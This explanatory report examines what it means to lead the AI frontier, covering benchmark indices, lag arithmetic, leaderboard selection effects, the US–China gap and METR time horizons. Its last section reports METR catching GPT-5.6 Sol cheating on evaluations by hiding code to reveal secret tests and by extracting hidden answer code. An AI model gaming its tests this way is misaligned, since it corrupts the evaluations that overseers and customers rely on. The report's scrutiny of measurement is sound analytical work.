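# What it means to lead the AI frontier, and what slowing down gives away

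## What does it mean to say that slowing down hands the frontier to rivals?

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the most advanced AI at a given time. The companies at or near it are the American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI and, some months behind them on most measures, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Since at least 2023, critics have urged these companies to pause or slow down so that safety work can keep up with the models. A common reply is that a developer that slows down hands the frontier to its rivals. Both "the frontier" and "hands" can mean several different things in this reply.

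Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes this argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that unconditional promise. Its introduction justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), of 8 July, repeats the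 passage almost word for word. The policy now replaces the old promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not undertake to follow alone, and some commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic is more cautious than the slogan, writing that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe and that the situation has not yet arisen. The prediction about safety research also depends on a premise missing from the introduction, that a company needs very strong models, or the money they earn, to study their dangers. How far behind a company can fall before it loses that ability is an open question. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), thinks that a company that falls behind keeps at least some influence. His "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices under pressure from recruits and customers,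 works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

The passage also doesn't name the rival. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. If those figures are right, a company that slows alone will probably lose ground to another American company well before a Chinese one catches it. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) distinguished commercial competition from national competition, arguing that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

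### Five kinds of lead

A lead is a developer's advantage over a specific rival on a specific measure. A developer can lead at different stages of building and releasing a model. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the developer rewards the model for good results on tasks. The developer may then use the finished model internally or give selected testers access before general release, when ordinary customers can use it. Every stage takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models.

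A company can slow one of these activities without slowing the others. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks but kept selling its existing models. ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* separates limits on the inputs and methods of AI research, which slow the growth of capability, from longer waits before release, which by themselves do not.

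The most visible lead is on published benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers often combine many benchmarks into an index that gives each model one score. On the index of Epoch AI, a research organisation, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American.

A lead in agents means being ahead at completing longer tasks. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps to finish a task. It runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. One measure of agents is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded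 the institute's earlier trends for time horizons in cyber security.

A ranking of released models misses any lead a company has in models that outsiders cannot buy. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei's estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

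A company can also lead in use and revenue. Reports usually give revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, such as a quarter's revenue times four. *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), written for TIME, lists late-2025 figures of $22 billion a year for Alibaba's cloud division and just over $20 billion for OpenAI. The Alibaba figure covers a large web-services business, so it is only an upper limit on what the company earned from AI models.

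The remaining lead is in compute. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese developers, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP that ChinaTalk cites.

Kahl and Mitre argue in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that the winner changes with the measure. They count five races between the United States and China: to innovate, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to build the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety, which both sides should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow and fragile lead in innovation and a far more precarious position in the other four. China, for instance, installs more industrial robots than any other country. A company's slowdown most directly affects the race to innovate, and on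 Kahl and Mitre's view a country could keep its lead there and still lose the wider contest.

Jamestown Foundation's *AI Leadership Depends on What is Measured* examined a Chinese benchmark report from October 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview led clearly on hard reasoning. On humanities tasks, the best American and Chinese models were almost level, at 77.10 and 76.96 out of 100. Among models small enough to run on a phone, the Chinese ones averaged 7.14 points more than foreign ones. Those models are long out of date, but the choice of tasks still partly determines who appears to lead.

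In Ostrovsky's article, the policy researcher Lennart Heim lists several things that companies and governments may be racing towards, including AI in the economy, robots and human-like general intelligence. He thinks the United States leads on most metrics but warns that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have." International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted in October 2026 that none of the four companies had defined "winning" in a filing or published a market-share target for 2027.

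### Rank, score gap and time

A lead on a given measure can be expressed as a rank, a score gap or a length of time. Rank gives only the order. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* uses rank, since its test is whether a Chinese developer will take first place on a major leaderboard. A score gap gives the distance in the units of the measure, and time gives it in months. Epoch AI has expressed one lead both ways, finding that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 index points, or four months.

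Those four months are a lag. A lag is how long ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. It looks backwards, along a path that the leader has already travelled. People often want a different number, the time until the follower reaches the leader's present level, and that is a forecast. If the leader has been gaining *a* points a month, the follower will gain *b* points a month and the gap is *g* points, then

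lag = *g* / *a*, and time to reach the leader's present level = *g* / *b*.

The two agree only when *a* and *b* are equal. Take a gap of 8 points and a leader that has gained 2 points a month. The lag is four months. A follower that gains 1 point a month will need eight months to cover the same ground, and one that gains 4 points will need two. (Real scores move in jumps, as new models come out, so the sums are only approximate.)

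AISI's cyber estimates illustrate how large the difference could be. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. If a leader moved at the faster rate and a follower one doubling behind moved at the slower rate, the follower's lag would be 4.7 months, but it would need 8 months to reach the leader's current level.

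The measured lag between open and closed models is easily confused with a forecast of when open models will catch up. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported an AISI official's view that open models might be five to seven months behind, alongside the expectation that they would match the cyber skills of Mythos. AISI's own *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models that have already been released. It found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter lag suggests that open models are now advancing through the same levels of skill faster than closed models did, but it doesn't establish when they will match Mythos.

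The distinction matters for an argument about slowing because a slowdown may not show up in the lag at all. Suppose the leader in the example stops at 160 points while the follower, at 152, keeps gaining 2 points a month.

| Months after the leader stops | Leader's score | Follower's score | Score gap | Lag | Leader's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 152 | 8 | 4 months | first |
| 2 | 160 | 156 | 4 | 4 months | first |
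| 4 | 160 | 160 | 0 | none | tied |
| 5 | 160 | 162 | −2 | none | second |

Two months after the leader stops, the follower has reached 156 and closed half the score gap, but the lag is still four months because the leader passed 156 two months before it stopped. Rank doesn't show the gap narrowing either. Estimating how long a lead would last after a halt requires knowing the score gap and how fast the follower's score is rising.

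Even a well-measured lag applies only to the metric used to measure it. SPAR, a research programme, compared 447 models in March 2026 and found that the gap between the United States and China varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric. The project was small and the figure is rough, but a spread even close to that size would be much larger than most of the delays that companies have proposed.

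### Three readings of "hands over"

On the mildest reading, the rival trains the same models on the same dates as it would have anyway, and overtakes the leader only because the leader has slowed. If the leader drops to a speed *s*, below the follower's speed *b*, the lead lasts *g* / (*b* − *s*) months, or eight months in the example above if the leader goes at half speed. The slowing company loses its place, and perhaps income and influence with it. But the most advanced AI in the world is never more advanced than it would have been without the slowdown. Any added danger would come from a less careful developer holding first place, or from the careful one no longer being able to do useful safety work.

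ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers would not keep their speed if American developers slowed down, because they gain from following closely. They can train on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation), and they can buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did. The IFP estimate is that compute alone gives American developers a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts this by about 6.5 months. If those numbers are right, slowing the leader would also slow the follower somewhat. But the evidence behind them is scarce, and because they concern China, they are of little use for estimating how much one American company gains from following another.

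A stronger reading is that the slowdown makes the rival faster. Customers might move to the rival and fund its research, or the rival might gain staff or chips. Dangerous models would then arrive earlier, which would harm the world as well as the company. This reading also needs more evidence. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, as Tech Trenches quotes it, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. The quoted words describe rivals overtaking Anthropic, which could happen without the rivals speeding up. Lost revenue speeds up a rival only if the rival receives it and spends it on better models, and ChinaTalk doubts that all the income American companies lost would go to Chinese ones.

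Slowing down may even help a company attract staff rather than lose them to rivals. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its reputation for responsible practices, though he is describing his own company. The largest transfer of chips in these sources is unrelated to a slowdown. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American export rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, more than double what Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year.

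The most serious reading is that a rival reaches a dangerous capability first. The threshold is a fixed level of ability, and an overall ranking only roughly predicts who will reach it first. Anthropic's policy defines several such levels. One is the ability to replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Another is the automation of AI research. Anthropic will count it as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Such automation could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. When Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he is worried about them being first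 in this sense.

Whether a slowdown lets a rival reach a given threshold first depends on how far the rival is from it and how long the slowdown delays the leader. The rival may well be closer than a composite index suggests. ChinaTalk judges that China is closest to the United States in agentic coding, which matters both for automating AI research and for cyberattacks. The length of the delay depends on what the leader slows. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a rule that developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to improve its successors. In his model, which has wide uncertainty, the rule delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Epoch AI puts the average American lead over China at seven months, so a two-month delay would probably not change which country gets there first. It could change the order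 between two American companies a few months apart if only the leader waited.

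## Who leads on published benchmarks, and by how much?

In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and Fable 5.2 was eighth. The top American companies are so close on published benchmarks that their order depends on which index is used, and the leader typically changes within two months.

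### How the two main indices work

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates its index as a weighted average of nine tests in four categories. Each category makes up a quarter of the score.

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects with thousands of source files |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated office software |
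| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks at a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific research tasks at the command line |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Research problems in physics |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, with marks for not inventing answers |
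| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Very hard academic questions |

The model works as an agent in five of these tests, which together carry 60% of the weight. Most of the nine give a percentage of tasks passed or questions answered. AA-Briefcase instead uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players from the results of their games. Artificial Analysis converts the rating with the formula

share of the marks = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

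with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1. A model rated 1,500 therefore gets half of the 15 points available, and another 100 Elo adds 0.75 of a point. The judges who compare two pieces of work for quality are themselves AI models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis spreads the comparisons among them to reduce any bias towards one company's style.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no fixed weights. Epoch AI collects results from many benchmarks, and a model doesn't need a result on every one. It then fits a formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams:

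expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α<sub>b</sub> (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together, and a model's ECI score is its C, rescaled for convenience. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them, so Epoch can put models from 2023 and 2026 on one scale. But a new model with few results has a poorly determined score that depends on which benchmarks people happened to run first. According to Aigazine, Epoch now uses each model's best result across its settings.

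### Different leaders in the same month

In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had what MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* called a record score on Epoch's index. The two indexes had also disagreed in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported Artificial Analysis scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch's index ranked the same three models in reverse order.

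Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from many academic fields, ranked the models in a different order again in September. In the version with tools, a model can look things up or run code before it answers. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces a comparison in which Astra came last with 57.2%, behind models at 63.6% to 65.0%. By November, the top score in the table for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* was 74.2%. Astra held the ECI record but was clearly behind on one of the best-known tests of academic knowledge. A model can lead a composite like the ECI despite a weak result on one test because strong results on others make up for it.

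Scores also depend on a model's settings. Developers let users choose how much effort a model spends on an answer, and Artificial Analysis gives Astra 57 points at the highest setting and 43 at the lowest, a difference larger than most of the gaps between companies. The treatment of refusals also affects rankings. Claude Fable 5 declined some test prompts for safety reasons, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer them instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers accepted these substitute answers, and much lower when they counted refusals as failures. Someone choosing a product may reasonably want the substitute answers included, but they are weak evidence of Fable 5's own ability.

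### The order at the end of November

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, with Opus 5.5 at 58, Astra at 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 55. Google's best model at the time, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 50. About a day later, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, according to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Carbon with 65 points, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The news list in Artificial Analysis's *Gemma 4* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on 17 November and describes Gemini 4 Neon, a day later, as a small gain over Carbon.

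Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* claims a score of 61 and third place. Republic World's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Neon AI Model* has the same 61, against 59 for Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol. All of these models are close together. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, points out that Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive setting, "max", and that one step down "everyone is tied at 62". (That is a point more than Google claims for Neon, so he may have been rounding generously.)

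Arena scores models by the preferences of visitors, who don't know which model wrote which answer. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site, lists Carbon at 1,527 points (±10), Argon at 1,520 (±5) and Neon at 1,512 (±8) in the general ranking for 23 to 29 November. Fable 5.2 had 1,502, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The likely explanation is that ordinary conversations seldom need Fable 5.2's extra ability. In Arena's separate ranking for building web pages, Fable 5.2 came first, two points ahead of Opus 5.5 and well within the margin of error.

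### From points to weeks

Epoch gave Astra 167 points in September, against 165 for a rival, and puts the growth of the best score at 14 to 15 points a year. Dividing the gap by the growth rate gives the lag:

2 / 15 of a year ≈ 6.9 weeks, and 2 / 14 of a year ≈ 7.4 weeks.

A two-point lead therefore amounted to about seven weeks, assuming that both scores are exact and that the frontier was moving at its average speed when it passed 165.

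Neither assumption is safe. If each score could be off by a point, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to four points, or from no lead to about 15 weeks. The average speed also looks too low for 2026. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* gives a best score of 173 in mid-November, six points above Astra's in September. The yearly trend would have added about three in that time. Epoch's figures for open-weight models also suggest faster progress, since a gap of 8 points that equals four months implies 24 points a year. At that speed, Astra's two-point lead equals little more than four weeks. Some of the apparent acceleration may be due to the timing of releases, and Epoch's scores can shift a little when it refits the formula to new results. A lead of three to seven weeks seems reasonable if the scores are right.

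The same calculation doesn't work for the Artificial Analysis index, because the company keeps changing the tests. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4 replaced three older tests in January 2026. No model had become worse. A growth rate calculated from the 73 points before that revision and the 58 points in October would be negative.

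Revisions can also change the order of models. The table shows scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on three versions of the index. The scores in the first row come from noze, and the rest come from Artificial Analysis.

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1, early September | 65.7 | 61.2 | Fable 5.1 ahead by 4.5 |
| 4.3, 9 September | 53 | 53 | level |
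| 5, after 27 October | 50 | 57 | Astra ahead by 7 |

The September tie comes from an Artificial Analysis (2026) notice, and the later score for Fable 5.1 from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. The difference between the same two models' scores changed by 11.5 points in under two months, which is more than the gap between first and fifth place in late November. Artificial Analysis explained that version 4.3 had harder coding tasks and more private questions, and the new order is quite possibly closer to the truth. But anyone who saw only the published numbers would think OpenAI had made a large gain that autumn. With version 5, Artificial Analysis also introduced a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale.

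The company has estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for its main index, based on repeated runs of certain models. That interval covers random variation between runs but not the choice of tests, which moved Astra and Fable 5.1 much further.

### How long first place lasts

Epoch AI counted 17 changes in first place from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median stay there was about seven weeks. Measured in time, Astra's lead in September was therefore about as long as a typical stay in first place.

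Some models hold the lead for much less time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of the Artificial Analysis index in early February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Later that month, The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Google's new model was four points ahead of it. Former leaders also soon drop down the list. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first of the 147 models on Epoch's index when Google released it in November 2025, and 55th of 240 a year later.

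A company can stay first for longer than any of its models, though. The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index in June with 64.9 points. Opus 5 succeeded it in July, followed by Fable 5.1 in early September and Opus 5.5 later that month. Anthropic seems to have held or shared first place for over four months by replacing its own models. If it had released nothing after June, GPT-6 Astra would have overtaken it on the revised index in September at the latest.

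### Saturation, bad questions and selective submission

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch's page for Gemini 3 Pro lists best scores of 100% on a set of mock mathematics competitions, 99% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and 97% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two models may differ greatly in ability and still get the same score on such a test. A saturated test therefore understates a lead, and a follower can appear to catch up because the leader's score has little room left to rise.

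Harder questions can reveal the differences again. In a cyber security example from noze, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from software flaws that had become known in the previous three months. The new version may be harder in itself, and its flaws are also less likely to have appeared in the training data. Artificial Analysis has dropped saturated tests for similar reasons and removed saturated questions from AA-Omniscience in October.

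Mistakes in the questions or the answer key also distort the scores. A model can lose a mark for a correct answer or gain one for repeating the examiner's mistake. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience and replaced the full Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. HLE-Diamond makes up 10% of the index, so if a tenth of its questions were faulty, they could account for up to one point, the whole difference between Opus 5.5 and Astra in October.

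Developers can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, since renamed. The study covered about two million votes cast between January 2024 and April 2025 on 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large developers had been able to test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

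Testing many versions raises the published score even when all of them are equally good, because the highest score is partly luck. With normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score on average about two standard errors above its true level. Neon's margin of 8 points on Arena corresponds to a standard error of about 4, if it is a 95% interval, so a developer who tested 27 such versions could expect to gain about 8 points from luck. In the November ranking, 8 points separated third place from sixth. The gain is larger if the versions differ in quality, but part of it then reflects a better model.

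The study also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's votes, while 83 open-weight models together had received under a third. When the researchers trained a small model on increasing amounts of such data, its win rate on a test built from similar questions roughly doubled. That is good evidence that a developer can train for the leaderboard, but because the test closely resembled Arena, the gain is weak evidence of ability on other tasks. Arena's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that any developer could submit more models.

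By late 2026 Arena added new models only after they had collected enough votes, and treated scores within the margin of error as ties. Neither rule stops a developer from testing many versions first. Artificial Analysis raised the weight it gives to tests with private questions or answers from 40% to 45% in September and to 60% in October, which makes it harder to train for the tests. But it still worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 before the public could see the model. Keeping questions private can also prevent a model from being tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's rules on keeping data would have exposed the private questions.

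### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead over China range from almost nothing to a year, largely because they measure different things. State of AI reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, describes the gap in model performance as "effectively closed". State of AI also notes that Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena by July, but never first place. In the previous edition of the AI Index, the gap, expressed as a percentage of the Arena score, fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025.

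Percentages of this kind make the gap look tiny. The zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary, and only differences between ratings have a meaning. In late November the best Chinese model in Arena's general ranking, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488 points to Carbon's 1,527, a difference of 2.6%. It was in 22nd place. Under the usual Elo formula, the expected share of votes for the stronger model is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56.

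So visitors would prefer Carbon's answer about 56 times in 100. For someone who wants a pleasant chatbot, the gap is nearly closed. The figure doesn't measure how well the two models would handle a long research task. In the ranking for web pages, the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, was ninth. The same formula predicts that Fable 5.2 would get about 60% of the votes against it.

Near-equal scores can also hide a lag, because a follower that reaches every level a few months late can always point to an American model it has just matched. State of AI cites DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had shown an early version of o1 in September 2024, and R1 came out in January 2025.

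The four-month lag Epoch reports on the ECI is between open-weight and closed models, so it doesn't directly measure how far China is behind. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but Google and Thinking Machines also release open models, and Chinese companies can keep their strongest models closed.

Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months is about Chinese and American models in general and isn't tied to a single index. He heads an American developer and wants the United States to keep "holding the line on export controls", so his estimate deserves some caution. Epoch's average of seven months for the American lead over China does fall within his range, though.

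The October revision of the Artificial Analysis index supports the idea that older tests made the followers look closer than they were. The gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight one widened from 3 points to 12. Hospodářské noviny reported that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight, and attributed this to a large share of secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, which suit expensive American models. If Chinese developers had trained their models to do well on public questions, those models would do worse on secret ones. But the revision also changed the subjects and made the tests harder, and either change could have widened the gap between models that had done equally well on easier work. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right, and because the scale changed, we can't convert the wider gap into a lead in months.

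## Who leads in agents that carry out long tasks?

Most of the strongest published results on long tasks come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but the measurements are too rough to show which company leads. The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

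### Why long tasks need their own measure

An agent that works through a long task has many chances to go wrong, and an early mistake can spoil everything that comes after it. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that the steps are independent and that one failure ruins the task. Then

chance of completing *n* steps = *p*<sup>n</sup>.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Number of steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
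|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

A model that scores 99.5% on a benchmark of short questions looks only slightly better than one that scores 99%, but it can handle tasks twice as long before its chance of success drops to a half.

The formula is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes. But short questions hardly test that skill either. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the knowledge needed for any single step. The accompanying paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes.

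The harness also matters more on a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness has to shorten, store or drop older material as the work goes on. The effect can be large. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test, a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

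The foundation treats Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness as the score to compare with other companies' models. If a rival scored 80% on that harness, it would be ahead of Astra in a like-for-like test but would look far behind Astra's better-known 99.9%. The higher score is still useful to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's software, but it would support a ranking only if the other models also ran with their developers' own context management.

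### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, with about five years' experience on average, to work as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task would count as two hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings, so it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

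METR then chooses a harness for the model by trying it on a small practice set. The agent makes six separate attempts at each task in a larger set of over a hundred, and reviewers check suspicious attempts for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 1 on very short tasks to nearly 0 on very long ones. One way to write it is

chance of success = σ(β (log<sub>2</sub> *H* − log<sub>2</sub> *t*)).

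Here *t* is the human time for the task, *H* is the 50% time horizon, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch's index. When *t* equals *H*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is exactly 50%. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%:

80% horizon = *H* / 2<sup>1.39/β</sup>.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

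An expert who already knows the project would probably finish faster than METR's human times suggest, because METR's testers come to each task with little background. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks. Both problems make it hard to say what a 12-hour horizon means in an office. They matter less for ranking models, since METR uses the same human times for every model. But a poor choice of tasks could favour one company's models over another's.

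The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs from their results on 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the AIs. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes the assumption roughly held, so this flaw affects the history of the trend more than comparisons between current leaders.

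### Intervals longer than a year of progress

In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, twice the figure for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released two months earlier (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The size of Anthropic's apparent lead was uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

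METR's earlier chart had horizons doubling about every four months, so the width of the interval can be turned into calendar time:

log<sub>2</sub>(66 / 5.3) ≈ 3.6 doublings, and 3.6 × 4 ≈ 15 months.

Fifteen months is much longer than the few weeks or months that usually separate the top American companies. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee explains that METR can find the upper limit of a model's ability only by using tasks that the model fails. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the set has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for many of them are guesses.

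METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. METR also says the chart shouldn't be read as a full record of the most capable models, and a later copy of the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon. A model that METR hasn't measured may therefore be stronger than the highest one on the chart.

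### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same type of harness. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR used to mark the task. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

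| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Compared with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About level |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 10 months ahead |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | At least 18 months ahead |

(The months in the last column again assume one doubling every four months.) Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that Sol also ranked behind Mythos under the usual rule. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of every model METR had measured. So whether OpenAI or Anthropic led that summer depends on the scoring rule.

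None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer, who doesn't get working software from a stolen answer. But it could underestimate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating if the loophole had been closed. Counting cheating as success could overestimate its ability, since finding the answer doesn't show that the model could have worked it out. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. If Sol cheated mostly on the tasks it found hardest, discarding those attempts would also make it look better than it was.

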